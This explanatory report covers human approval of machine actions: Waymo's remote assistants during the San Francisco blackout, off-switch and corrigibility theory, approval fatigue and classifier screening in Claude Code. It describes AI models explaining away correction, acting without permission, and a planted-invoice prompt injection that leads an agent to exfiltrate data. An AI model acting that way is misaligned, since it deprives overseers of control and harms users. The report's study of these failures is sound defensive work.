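When the report came out, Senator Markey's office announced that he was preparing a bill to set standards for latency and for the location and qualifications of remote assistants. He also called for federal oversight in a letter to the federal road safety regulator. A California bill would set requirements for remote assistants and remote drivers, with civil penalties for violations (California Senate Judiciary Committee analysis, *SB 1246 (Cortese)*, 2026).

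A single latency limit would suit remote assistance poorly, because an answer about a parked lorry may still be good after two seconds, while one about a cyclist may be out of date after half a second. A rule could instead limit the age of the information behind an answer, with a shorter limit when the scene is changing faster, or require the car to check the answer before using it.

### Approvals that go out of date

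The risk of a stale approval depends on how fast the situation changes. If relevant changes happen at random, at an average rate of λ, the chance of at least one during a delay of length *t* is

1 − e^(−λ*t*)

Suppose a car asks a remote assistant a question, and something relevant to the answer changes every 20 seconds on average. A network delay of half a second gives a 2.5% chance that the answer is stale when it arrives. If the assistant takes ten seconds to decide, the chance is 39%. For a database whose use changes once a month on average, an approval that takes two days has about a 6% chance of being stale. A faster network hardly helps in either case, because most of the delay comes from the person deciding.

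An expiry time limits how old an approval can get, but it does not detect changes before the deadline. It also cancels approvals that are still good. A more precise remedy is to attach conditions to the approval and have the machine recheck them at execution.

In the earlier database example, a colleague connected a billing service to the database after the agent asked to delete it but before the owner approved. The owner could instead approve the deletion on condition that nothing has connected to the database for 30 days and that a same-day backup has passed a restore test. The enforcement point would check both conditions just before the deletion, find the new connection and refuse.

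A remote assistant might approve a self-driving car's path around a parked lorry, provided the oncoming lane is clear and nobody is standing in front of the lorry. Passing the lorry takes several seconds, so the car has to keep checking these conditions as it moves and work out the last point at which it can still pull back.

Robotaxi companies describe something similar. Zoox told Markey's office that its robotaxi would not act on stale guidance that "conflicts with reality or presents a safety risk". Waymo said its driving system can reject an assistant's suggestions. These are general promises to use the car's own judgment. At least one Waymo car followed incorrect remote advice and illegally passed a school bus. An explicit condition is easier to test because an engineer can make it false and see whether the car stops.

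Conditions cover only the changes that someone thought to list. For example, a test for 30 days without connections could miss a payroll system that reads the database once a quarter. A compromised agent can also falsely report that every condition holds, so the enforcement point should read the connection log itself. Even then, a service could connect between the check and the deletion. The system can prevent this by blocking new connections before it checks.

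If the conditions on an approval are too strict, small, harmless changes will keep cancelling it, and the agent will have to ask again each time and may never finish. The approver should therefore set conditions only on facts that would have changed their decision, such as a new connection, and ignore others, such as a small change in the size of the database.

### When asking pays

Some questions are not worth the wait. The decision depends on six quantities:

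- *p*, the chance that the proposed action is bad
- *h*, the harm if a bad action goes ahead
- *b*, the benefit if a good action goes ahead
- *d*, the share of bad actions that the approver catches
- *f*, the share of good actions that the approver wrongly refuses
- *c*, the cost of the delay, including the approver's time

Harm and benefit are relative to doing nothing, which therefore has a value of zero. If the agent acts at once, the average result is

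(1 − *p*)*b* − *ph*

If it asks first, the approver lets through a share 1 − *f* of the good actions and 1 − *d* of the bad ones, and the delay costs *c* either way:

(1 − *p*)(1 − *f*)*b* − *p*(1 − *d*)*h* − *c*

Subtracting the first expression from the second shows that asking beats acting when

*p·d·h* > (1 − *p*)·*f·b* + *c*

Waiting for an answer is worthwhile when the harm that the approver prevents on average is greater than the benefit lost through wrongful refusals plus the losses caused by the delay.

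Suppose that 1% of actions are bad, the approver catches 70% of them and wrongly refuses 5% of good ones, a good action is worth 100, and the delay loses 5. Asking then loses an average of 4.95 from wrong refusals and 5 from delay, or 9.95 in total. If a bad action does harm of 100,000, asking prevents an average harm of 700 and is far better than acting without approval. If a bad action does harm of 1,000, asking prevents an average of only 7, so the agent should act without asking. The loss and the benefit are equal at a harm of about 1,420.

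The inequality compares asking only with acting, but the agent could also drop the idea. The table adds that option.

| Harm of a bad action | Act at once | Ask first | Do nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 89 | 86 | 0 |
| 10,000 | −1 | 59 | 0 |
| 100,000 | −901 | −211 | 0 |

With a harm of 100,000, asking prevents most of the expected loss but is still worse than doing nothing, because the approver misses three bad actions in ten. Asking is the best of the three options only when the harm is between about 1,420 and 29,700. Above that range, asking is worthwhile only if the approver catches more bad actions or the action is made safer. At 100,000, without a safer action, the approver would have to catch more than 91% of bad actions. A tested backup may be easier to arrange, since it reduces the harm *h* directly.

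The same calculation shows how long it is worth waiting. If the harm is 10,000 and each hour of delay causes a loss of 5, asking remains the best option for just under 13 hours. After that, the agent would have done better to abandon the task at the start. For a car stopped in a motorway lane, doing nothing is dangerous, so the benefit of moving is large, a wrongful refusal is very harmful, and each second of delay adds to *c*. These effects raise the right side of the inequality and can make asking the worse choice even when a mistake would be serious.

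Using an average value of *p* can also lead to the wrong decision. Suppose one action in eleven has a 10% chance of being bad and the other ten have a 0.1% chance each. The average is still 1%, so with a harm of 1,000, an agent that applies the inequality to the average would not ask about any of them. But for the risky action, the left side is 70 and the right side is 9.5, so the agent should ask about that one and carry out the rest. A rule that separates risky actions from routine ones can therefore be worth more than a faster approver.

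The numbers are hard to obtain. Bad actions may be too rare to count, and *d* and *f* depend on how well approvers judge when they are busy or tired. The value of *p* is a particular problem if the agent supplies it, because an overconfident agent will conclude that it seldom needs to ask.

### The off-switch game

Some AI safety theory studies machines that decide for themselves whether to act or wait for an answer. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) analyzes when a machine would have reason to let a person stop it. In the model, a robot's goal is to do what is best for a human, but it has incomplete information about what that is. It can act at once, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait for the human to allow it or switch the robot off. The action has a value *U*, which the human knows and the robot can only estimate. Switching off has a value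 of zero.

Suppose the robot believes an action has a 90% chance of being worth 10 and a 10% chance of being worth −50. Acting at once is worth 9 − 5 = 4 on average. If the human always decides correctly, waiting is worth 9 on average, because the human allows the good action and stops the bad one, so the robot gains 5 by waiting. The ask-or-act inequality gives the same result when the approver is perfect and delay does no harm, since *p·h* = 0.1 × 50 = 5.

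For the general case, let π(*U*) be the probability that the human allows an action of value *U*. The robot's gain from waiting is

Δ = E[π(*U*)·*U*] − max(E[*U*], 0)

where E means the average over everything the robot thinks possible. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that Δ is never negative if the human decides perfectly. It is above zero if the robot thinks the action could turn out either good or bad. The gain comes entirely from the information in the human's answer. If the switch were as likely to stop good actions as bad ones, as a lightning strike would be, the robot would gain nothing by leaving it connected.

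Human error can make waiting worth less than acting at once. If a robot is certain that an action is worth 10 but expects the human to refuse it wrongly 1% of the time, it values waiting at 9.9 and so acts immediately. The researchers give the example of a driverless car taking a toddler to preschool. It would be irresponsible to give the child an off switch, because the car knows what it should do and the toddler is a poor judge of driving.

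Between these extremes, the robot's uncertainty competes with the human's unreliability. Agrawal, Ebadian and Hammond (2026), in *The Multi-Agent Off-Switch Game*, derived the exact boundary for one common model. The robot's estimate of *U* follows a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ. The human makes mistakes at a rate that β controls, and mistakes become rarer as the stakes rise. The robot does at least as well by waiting when

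|μ| ≤ σ² / (2β)

For example, an action might have an expected value of 10 and a standard deviation of 10. If β is 2, the human wrongly refuses an action worth 10 less than 1% of the time. The right side of the inequality is 25, so the robot waits. If β is 8, the human refuses it 22% of the time, the right side falls to 6.25 and the robot acts. The robot also acts without asking if β is 2 but it is more confident, with a standard deviation of 5, because the right side is again 6.25.

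This formula depends heavily on the assumed pattern of mistakes. The model rules out an approver who taps "yes" without reading and is therefore as likely to miss a disaster as a minor problem. In *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game*, Wängberg and colleagues (2017) called the model's assumptions about beliefs and errors typically unrealistic. They worked out the robot's choice for any pattern of beliefs and errors and found that it depends on only five statistics.

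Designers might make a machine less certain so that it obeys more readily, but too much uncertainty makes it less useful. In simulations by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, a robot was most useful when its uncertainty matched the evidence. Extra uncertainty made it more likely to wait but worse at picking an action to propose, and the loss grew with the number of available actions.

### Where the argument for deferring breaks down

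The game gives a machine a reason to defer only if its uncertainty is well founded. A machine with a faulty model of what people want may be confidently wrong, and then it has no reason to wait. In *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, Carey (2017) argues that designers should allow for errors in the first version of an advanced system, and should want it to accept human redirection even if its code contains them.

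*CIRL Corrigibility is Fragile* (Freedman and Gleave, 2022) describes a robot convinced that its owner loves vanilla ice cream. When the owner asks for chocolate, the robot can conclude that the owner just won't admit to liking a plain flavor. More generally, a machine that treats answers as evidence can explain away unexpected ones.

Freedman and Gleave also changed the game's other assumptions one at a time. In one version, the robot has 100 rounds and two possible actions, one worth −1 and the other worth 1. It proposes the bad action and the human tells it to switch off. The robot correctly concludes that the action was bad, but it stays on because it may find a better one in the remaining 99 rounds. Adding a third answer, "wait", solves this. The human can then refuse one proposal without ending the work, and an order to switch off means no other action is worth trying. Approval systems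 can likewise offer separate answers for refusing an action and stopping the whole task.

When asking causes delay or annoyance, asking every time is no longer the best policy. Freedman and Gleave describe a household robot that requests permission before it picks up a mug or rinses a plate. It would rarely do anything unwanted, but it would be too annoying to be useful. Asking about each step gives the approver simpler questions, which are easier to answer correctly, but adds a delay each time. Approving a long plan takes only one answer, but the approver is more likely to misjudge it.

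### When each side knows something the other does not

In the original game, the human has all the relevant knowledge. Approvers rarely do. For example, an agent may have read thousands of files that its approver has never opened. In *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024) studied what happens when each side has private information but the human reasons perfectly and both want the same result.

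In their example, a person wants an AI assistant to delete some files. The person knows whether the computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system. The assistant knows whether the deletion code is legacy or modern. All four combinations are equally likely, and the table gives the value of running the code in each.

| Operating system | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 (the computer crashes) |
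| Version 2.0 | −1 (nothing happens) | +5 |

If the assistant always asks, the person learns nothing about the code from the request. On version 1.0 the code is worth −1 on average, so the person refuses. On version 2.0 it is worth 2 on average, so the person agrees. The average result over all four cases is 1.

The pair can do better if the assistant runs legacy code without asking and asks only about modern code. The person then knows that any request concerns modern code, and agrees only when the version is 2.0. The average result rises to 7/4. An assistant that optimizes only for the shared result will therefore sometimes act without permission, even though the person never makes a mistake.

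This result depends on the request containing so little information. If the assistant can state which type of code it has, the person can make the right choice in all four cases, the average rises to 2, and always asking becomes the best policy. Garber and colleagues proved more generally that if the assistant can pass on everything it has observed, at least one best policy has it always defer. This supports, in theory, including the relevant facts in approval requests, provided that the approver can trust and absorb them.

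Partial improvements in information or communication have less predictable effects on how often the assistant asks. In a variant with three versions of the operating system, when the person knows only the first digit of the version number, the assistant always asks. If the person learns the full number, the best policy has the assistant run one type of code without asking, and the average result rises from 1 to 4/3. Letting the assistant send a message too short to convey everything it knows can also make it ask less often. If both play as well as possible, the extra information never makes the pair's results worse, even when it leads the assistant to defer less.

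These examples prove only that such cases exist. Garber and colleagues leave open how often they arise, and their model assumes a single decision and no penalty for asking. They also warn that the shared score may not capture everything the person cares about. A person may want to be asked before anyone deletes their files, even if asking leads to slightly worse results on average.

Adding more machines can also weaken deference. Agrawal and colleagues found that two agents that would each wait for approval when acting alone may not wait when acting together if their actions help or hinder each other. They will still wait if the value of their joint action is simply the sum of the separate values.

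Some researchers have responded by designing for deference directly instead of relying on uncertainty to produce it. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) proposes a design that scores deference separately from task success and ranks it above any gain on the task. Its proof allows for imperfect learning, but the guarantee weakens as the errors grow. An enforcement point outside the agent imposes a similar priority without relying on what the agent has learned. It prevents the agent from acting without an answer, even when acting would have been better.

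## Can approvers keep up, and do they judge well?

An agent that always waits for approval depends on a person being available and paying attention. If hundreds of machines send requests at once, the answers come late. A person who faces a long run of routine requests may answer promptly without thinking about them.

### The San Francisco blackout

On 20 December 2025, a substation fire cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo's robotaxis treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns. Sometimes a car asks a remote assistant to confirm that it can cross, and it waits at the junction until someone answers. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world*, its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. But confirmation requests spiked, a backlog formed, and the waiting cars added to traffic jams.

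Waymo (2026) gave a timeline in a filing to California's Public Utilities Commission. Some traffic signals failed as early as noon, and the cars kept operating for hours. At about 3 PM, Waymo began returning cars to its depot because some of its own buildings had lost power. At about 5 PM, confirmation requests rose far above their usual level and answers slowed. Waymo suspended the service at about 5:55 PM, told its cars to park or return, and resumed service in most areas the next day.

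Between noon and 11 PM, 829 Waymo cars were in the blacked-out area at some point. They made 1,593 stops of at least two minutes that met the regulator's definition of a car unable to proceed without outside help. In more than 96% of these stops, the car eventually drove on by itself, and people had to retrieve the car in the rest. The total includes some stops caused by ordinary congestion and can count the same car several times. KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026) and the county's transportation authority (SFCTA, 2026) both describe more than 1,500 stalled cars, which is nearly twice as many as Waymo had there.

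According to SFCTA, the stalled cars delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on the way to two fires, including the one at the substation. One city dispatcher spent 53 minutes on hold with Waymo's hotline for first responders. Dispatchers called that line 31 times, according to KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures*.

The loss of cellular service may have made things worse. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) reported that the blackout knocked out cellular service and that experts suspected the cars had lost contact with their assistants. *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, by the legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith, raises the same possibility, and also suggests that the cars may have rejected the assistants' suggestions or that Waymo may have sorted and assigned the requests badly. Waymo's explanation to the regulator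 mentions only the number of requests. A car with no signal looks the same from the street as one waiting for an assistant, and none of these accounts establishes how much the network contributed.

In Fortune, Philip Koopman, an emeritus professor at Carnegie Mellon University who studies the safety of self-driving cars, called the episode an "operational management failure" rather than a failure of the cars' software, because Waymo could not help so many cars at once. He thought the company should have suspended service as soon as its cars began having trouble. The timeline partly supports him, since Waymo knew by 3 PM that the outage had reached its buildings and kept carrying passengers for almost an hour after the requests surged.

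Waymo's main remedy is to have its cars request confirmation less often. It introduced the confirmations out of caution early on, when its fleet was smaller. Now it can mark a region as blacked out, which gives cars there more context and reduces their requests. An internal alert also warns staff when questions about dead signals suddenly increase. Fewer confirmations shorten the queue but also give assistants fewer chances to catch a car's mistake. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how often an assistant would have answered "no", which Waymo does not report in its accounts of the blackout.

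### How a queue forms

Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reports about 70 assistants on duty worldwide for a fleet of 3,000 cars as of February 2026. Judging whether 70 is enough requires knowing how often the cars request help. Interiano (2026), in *Aurora's Responses to Request for Information*, told Senator Markey only that the frequency "varies" for Aurora's driverless trucks. Waymo's letter to the senator treats the rate as a trade secret, but says that an answer takes "a matter of seconds" on average and that the car resolves most of its requests before anyone replies.

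The rest of this calculation rests on assumptions. Suppose that all 3,000 cars are on the road, that each request takes an assistant 30 seconds, and that any assistant can answer any request. One person then handles 120 requests an hour, and 70 people handle 8,400. With *N* cars that each make *r* requests an hour, *m* assistants and *s* hours of work per request, the share of capacity in use is

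ρ = *N·r·s* / *m*

At one request per car per hour, the assistants receive 3,000 requests an hour and use 36% of their capacity. At three requests per car, they receive 9,000, 600 more than they can answer, so the queue grows by 600 every hour. A request that arrives at the end of the first hour waits 600/8,400 of an hour, or about 4 minutes. Once ρ exceeds 1, the wait after *t* hours is (ρ − 1)*t* hours.

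| Requests per car per hour | Total per hour | Share of capacity | Wait after one hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3,000 | 36% | Almost none |
| 2 | 6,000 | 71% | Almost none |
| 3 | 9,000 | 107% | 4 minutes |
| 4 | 12,000 | 143% | 26 minutes |
| 6 | 18,000 | 214% | 69 minutes |

A manager who watches only waiting times would get little warning that a large team is near its limit. If requests arrive at random, standard queueing theory predicts an average wait of only about five seconds for a team of 70 assistants working at 95% of capacity. A 13% increase in requests would take the team past its limit, and the wait would then grow for as long as the surge lasted.

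Staffing for the average works when the cars' problems are independent. An hour that brings 3,000 requests on average will almost never bring more than 3,200, because random variation across cars mostly cancels out. This fails in a blackout, when every car in the area faces the same question at once.

Requests from one city can overload the whole team. Suppose all 829 cars from the San Francisco blackout had been on the road at the same time, while the other 2,171 cars in the fleet each sent one request an hour. The queue would start to grow once each San Francisco car sent about 7.5 requests an hour, or one every eight minutes. In a district where every traffic light is out, a car could easily reach that rate if it sent a request at most of the junctions it came to.

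A surge of requests can also generate more requests, because a car waiting for an answer can block another car, which then sends its own request. In the pictures from San Francisco, Smith noticed robotaxis blocking other robotaxis. An answer to the second car may be useless until the first has moved, so a system that handles each request separately may spend time on cars that cannot move yet.

### Getting through a surge

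Hiring enough people for the worst hour would be expensive. On the same assumptions, a surge to ten requests per car per hour would require 250 assistants on duty, compared with 25 in an ordinary hour. Waymo told San Francisco's supervisors in March 2026 that it can add assistants when demand rises and has improved its staffing for major incidents, but its representatives would not give numbers.

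A company can also answer the most urgent requests first, and SFCTA reports that Waymo is creating a triage system. Triage changes who waits but does not shorten the queue. A car in front of a fire station should go ahead of one that has already parked, and a dispatcher's phone call should not wait in the same queue as either. A state law gave companies until 1 July 2026 to staff a line on which first responders can reach a person within 30 seconds. Specialisation makes triage harder because Waymo sends each request only to assistants certified for that type, so the queue for difficult requests can grow while other assistants are idle.

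Many requests in a blackout are nearly identical, so one answer can serve them all. Someone can confirm once that a district has no power and that its dark signals count as four-way stops. Waymo's regional marking works roughly like this. Each car must still check that its own junction is clear. A mistake in the shared answer would reach every car at once.

Suspending service early reduces the number of machines that can send requests. If the surge in the example ended after an hour and requests fell back to 3,000, the assistants would clear the backlog of 600 in about seven minutes. According to Zoox's letter to Senator Markey, the company monitors its assistants' workload and can make fewer robotaxis available when that workload is too high.

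Waymo tried early suspension when a storm flooded parts of the Bay Area on 18 November 2026. According to The Machine Record's *Waymo suspended its Bay Area robotaxi service* (2026), the company tracked the storm and reduced its fleet before pausing the service at about 11 AM. Some cars still got stuck. One blocked a flooded junction and water disabled another. Campbell (2026), in *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck*, reported traffic jams around several stopped cars. A smaller fleet leaves fewer cars to get stuck, but those already on the road still have to return to base or park.

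### A wrong answer in Austin

A remote assistant who answers promptly can still be wrong. On the morning of 12 January 2026, a school bus in Austin, Texas, stopped to pick up children, with its red lights flashing and both stop arms out. An empty Waymo car coming the other way was the first vehicle to stop for it. The car sent a remote assistant in Michigan the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past the bus while the stop arms were still out, though nobody was hurt.

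These are preliminary findings from *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) by the NTSB, the US agency that investigates transport accidents. The NTSB does not explain why the assistant said no. Network delay is an unlikely reason, since Waymo's American centres have faster connections than its foreign ones and the bus was signalling throughout. Five human drivers also passed the bus illegally, four of them before the assistant answered. Their behaviour might have made the bus look inactive, but the NTSB does not suggest this.

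A Waymo car can reject an assistant's advice, but this is weak protection when the car asks whether a bus is signalling, as in Austin, because it has no firm answer of its own to check the assistant's against. It works better when the car has separate evidence, such as a cyclist who has just entered the path that the assistant suggested.

The question also gave both answers the same weight, although a wrong "yes" only makes the car wait briefly behind a bus that is not loading, while a wrong "no" sends it past children who may be crossing the road. A safer design would keep the car stopped, even after an answer of "I can't tell", until the assistant confirmed that the lights were off and the arms folded.

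The car might not have waited even if it had never asked. In December 2025, Waymo recalled 3,067 vehicles to fix software that could make them slow or stop for a school bus and then pass it. According to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026), the US road safety regulator, NHTSA, opened a new inquiry on 9 November 2026 into whether that fix was adequate. Most of the incidents it is examining happened after Waymo declared the update complete. Austin's school district recorded 19 violations and Atlanta's schools six.

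Waymo says it has received no school-bus citations since March 2026 (St-Pierre, 2026, *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions*). The NTSB has not yet given a probable cause for the January incident, and it is unclear how many of the other violations involved a remote assistant. The Austin case therefore shows that a remote assistant's wrong answer can override a machine's caution, but not how often this happens.

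### When permitted steps add up to a forbidden result

The Austin assistant could see everything they needed to know in the scene in front of the car, but an AI agent's approver may need to know what happened several steps earlier. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks an agent to check supplier invoices and send the auditor "summary totals only". Text planted in a supplier's note makes the agent copy the raw invoices into a file called report.csv. The agent then asks permission to send report.csv to the auditor.

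In this request, the agent may use e-mail, the auditor is an approved recipient, and the approver sees the true file name. The e-mail is forbidden only because of the file's contents, which depend on an earlier step. Effect binding does not help because the action that runs is exactly the one the user approved.

The researchers tested four ways of presenting such requests. They recruited 80 volunteers through social media and assigned 20 to each display. Each person made 12 decisions, half of them about requests that broke the user's instructions, for 960 decisions in all. The third and fourth displays contained the same facts. The third listed them in time order, while the fourth, called the Cumulative Consent Ledger, put the user's original restriction at the top and combined the relevant steps into one statement. In the invoice example, it showed the approver that the attachment came from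 raw invoice rows and would go to the auditor.

| What the approver saw | Forbidden requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median decision time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
| Exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
| Details, the user's restriction and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
| The same facts, organised by consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

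Most of the improvement came from giving people more of the facts. The benefit of organising them is less certain. After adjusting for differences between people and scenarios, Hossain and colleagues estimated that the ledger reduced wrong approvals by 7.9 percentage points compared with the log (95% interval from a 19.7-point reduction to a 3.8-point increase). The ledger probably helps, but the study was too small to rule out no effect. When violations ran through several intermediate files, people approved 7 of 30 with either display.

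The fuller displays also take longer to read. A reviewer who needs 33 seconds per request instead of 16 can handle about half as many, so a company that improves its approval screen may need twice the staff to avoid a queue. People refused more legitimate requests when the displays were more detailed. Even with the best display, they approved almost a quarter of the forbidden requests. Half of all requests in the test were forbidden, and reviewing requests was the participants' only task.

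### Approving by habit

Real approvers seldom see a bad request. Users of the coding agent Claude Code approve 97% of its permission prompts, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). An earlier company figure was about 93%. These rates do not prove carelessness, because a perfect reviewer would approve 99% of requests if 99% were harmless. Testing whether approvers are paying attention requires planting requests they should refuse.

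Anthropic tested whether approvers refuse dangerous commands by having 1,053 paid professional testers work on coding tasks in a test environment. Partway through each session, one permission prompt changed to show a clearly dangerous command. The testers refused it 13.6% of the time. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

The decline fits *habituation*, in which people stop noticing a warning they see repeatedly. It might also reflect who was still in the sample, since testers who clicked quickly may have been more likely to reach 50 prompts. The testers had no code of their own to lose, which could have made them less careful than real users, although they knew someone was evaluating them. Anthropic also has a commercial interest in the result because it offers an automated alternative.

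Earlier research on warnings found much the same behaviour. Hossain and colleagues cite studies in which few people read phone apps' permission screens and many accepted familiar-looking consent dialogs without weighing them. A related problem is *automation bias*, the tendency to trust a machine's conclusion instead of checking it. Explanations can increase this trust unless they also make checking easier. In one study of AI agents that Hossain and colleagues cite, a display that helped people find errors faster also made them more confident when they were wrong. The ledger could have the same effect if its summary were mistaken, so each statement in it links to the recorded events.

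Asking is less useful when the approver catches fewer bad actions. In the previous section's example, where the approver caught 70% of bad actions, asking was the best choice if the harm from a bad action was between about 1,420 and 29,700. If the approver catches 13.6%, that range narrows to between about 7,300 and 10,300. If the approver catches only 5%, asking is never the best choice, and the agent should either act at once or abandon the action.

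Frequent prompts also lead people to turn some or all of them off. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls the underlying problem "approval fatigue". By June 2026, about half of active users of the command-line version of Claude Code had written rules that let some commands run without a prompt, and a quarter of interactive sessions began with permission checks switched off. A strict approval requirement can therefore provide less protection than a moderate one that people leave on.

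Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans that the agent proposes before it starts work, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. Users may reject a plan because they would prefer a different approach, so the 39% does not measure how well they spot danger. Still, the difference suggests that people review requests more carefully when they come less often and concern the whole task.

### Letting software screen the requests

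Software can examine every request first, so that people see only the few that need a decision. Anthropic made this the default for many Claude Code users in August 2026, calling it auto mode. A *classifier*, a model that sorts actions into acceptable and dangerous, checks each tool call and lets acceptable ones run without asking the user. When it blocks a call, the agent looks for a safer route or asks the user. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking for approval.

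In the study with paid testers, the classifier blocked 89% of the same dangerous commands but let 116 through, and its performance did not decline as sessions went on. This result and the high refusal rates that Kodathala and colleagues found for language models shown a full description of the action are evidence that software can screen requests better than an inattentive person.

A person who reviews commands after the classifier might catch few of those. The testers refused only 6 of the 116 (5%), compared with 13.6% of all dangerous commands. Commands that fool the classifier seem to fool people too, so the two checks are not independent. But the testers saw the dangerous command among many routine ones. Someone who saw only a few prompts a day might do better, though the study did not test that.

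Screening helps mainly by changing which calls reach the person. Suppose an agent makes 10,000 tool calls, of which 10 are dangerous. Suppose also that the classifier catches 89% of the dangerous calls and wrongly blocks 0.4% of the harmless ones, a rate Anthropic reported for an earlier version on real traffic. It would block about 49 calls, nine of them dangerous, and miss one dangerous call. One in every five or six calls the person reviewed would then be dangerous, compared with one in a thousand without screening. Rare targets are easy to miss, so the higher proportion should help people stay alert.

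Error rates depend heavily on what the classifier has to judge.

| Test | Result |
|---|---|
| Dangerous commands planted in the tester study | Missed 11% |
| Real traffic, earlier version | Missed 17% |
| Attacks by Apollo Research, an AI safety company | Missed 12%, falling to 7% after improvements |
| Ambiguous tasks, earlier version | Missed 81% |

The last figure comes from *Measuring the Permission Gate*, an independent study of tasks in which the user's aim was clear but the permitted targets or the level of risk were not. Machine Heart's *Can Claude Code’s Auto Mode Replace Human Review?*, a summary of the study, gives the miss rate as 81% across 128 scenarios. The classifier missed many of the risky changes because the agent made them through file edits that auto mode did not send to it. A gateway has the same weakness if some of the agent's traffic can avoid it.

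Anthropic also commissioned a prompt injection test, in which none of 720 attempts succeeded against three Claude models with auto mode on. But the success rate against the company's latest models was only 0.09% even with the permission checks off, so the classifier had little left to stop. Screening had a clearer effect on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, where OpenAI's automated review reduced the success rate from 19% to about 6%.

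Evidence from actual use supports the same conclusion but is weaker. Among sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. But users chose their own mode, and those who chose manual approval may have been doing riskier work. According to Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production*, the agent also works nine times longer between interruptions in auto mode than it did under the previous default.

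Most classifiers judge one call at a time and can miss a forbidden sequence, as people do. Hossain and colleagues built a monitor for this problem. It records where each file came from, and a new file inherits the history of everything the agent read while making it. If *L*(*z*) is the set of sources behind a file *z*, then a file *z*′ made from *z*₁ to *z*ₖ satisfies

*L*(*z*′) ⊇ *L*(*z*₁) ∪ … ∪ *L*(*z*ₖ)

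In the invoice example, a cautious rule keeps the raw invoices' label on report.csv wherever the file goes, even if the agent copied nothing sensitive into it. Before each important action, the monitor compares the labels with the user's restriction and returns "allowed", "violation" or "unknown".

The researchers tested the monitor on two small language models, with attacks planted in their tasks. When the system blocked both violations and actions it could not judge, forbidden actions fell from 52 to 6 in 120 runs for one model and from 58 to 7 for the other. Each model completed four fewer of its 120 harmless tasks. In a separate test, the monitor caught 69 of 80 violations that depended on earlier steps, but only 16 when the researchers removed its memory of those steps. The monitor also depends on complete records. With some missing, it caught 51 of the 80, and the agent completed only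 77% of its harmless tasks because the monitor blocked whatever it could not judge.

Hossain and colleagues suggest that the system send the unknown cases to a person with a list of the missing evidence. The software would then decide the cases that the records can settle, leaving the person fewer, harder questions. Anthropic instead divides the work by stakes, and still advises users to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. That advice makes sense only if people read those few requests more carefully than the testers read theirs. A company can check this by planting known bad requests among the real ones and counting how many its approvers refuse.

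## What should a machine do when the link fails?

During the San Francisco blackout, Waymo's assistants were working but had more requests than they could answer. A machine that loses its link cannot reach an assistant, so it has to notice the loss by itself and follow a plan its designers made beforehand.

### Heartbeats and timeouts

A machine that is working normally may not notice for hours that nobody can reach it. Engineers solve this with a *heartbeat*, a short message that one side sends at regular intervals to show that it is still there. The other side restarts a timer whenever a heartbeat arrives, and treats the link as lost if the timer reaches a set limit, the *timeout*.

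Networks lose some messages even when they work, so a short timeout causes false alarms. A long timeout lets the machine carry on for longer with nobody able to stop it. Let Δ be the number of seconds between heartbeats, *q* the chance that the network loses any one of them, and *k* the number of losses in a row that triggers the alarm. If the losses are independent, the number of false alarms per hour is

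(3,600 / Δ) × (1 − *q*) × *q*ᵏ

The table assumes one heartbeat a second, a 5% loss rate and cars moving at 50 km/h.

| Missed heartbeats before the alarm | False alarms for one car | False alarms in a fleet of 1,000 | Distance travelled before the alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | One every 7 minutes | 8,550 an hour | 28 m |
| 3 | One every 2.3 hours | 428 an hour | 42 m |
| 5 | One every 39 days | About one an hour | 69 m |

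In practice, losses come in bursts, so five is not as easy a choice as it looks. An underpass that blocks the signal for eight seconds triggers every alarm in the table. A nine-second timeout would ignore the underpass, but after a real failure the machine would travel 125 metres before the timeout expired. Engineers should therefore set the timeout from a record of how long gaps last on their routes, because the average loss rate is a poor guide to their length.

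How much those extra seconds matter depends on what the machine needs the link for. A robotaxi that steers itself can cover 125 metres as safely without a link as with one, whereas nobody would be steering a remotely driven car. An AI agent that deletes 100 files a second will delete 6,000 during a one-minute timeout, and its supervisor's stop button won't work during that time.

Large drones wait much longer before declaring the command link to their remote pilot lost. *Initial Assessment of Lost Command and Control Link Procedures*, a NASA paper by Sakakeeny, Thipphavong and colleagues, describes timeouts proposed to ICAO, the UN's aviation agency. Within 30 nautical miles of its departure or arrival airport, a drone would declare the link lost after 30 seconds. Elsewhere, it would wait 240 seconds. At 200 knots, a drone flies about 3 km in 30 seconds and 25 km in 240 seconds. The long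 wait is tolerable because the autopilot holds a steady course and other aircraft are usually far away.

A designer can also have the machine respond in stages instead of relying on one timeout. After two missed heartbeats, a car might refuse new passengers, which does little harm if the alarm is false. After ten, it might slow down and look for a place to stop.

### Outage, slow answer or jamming?

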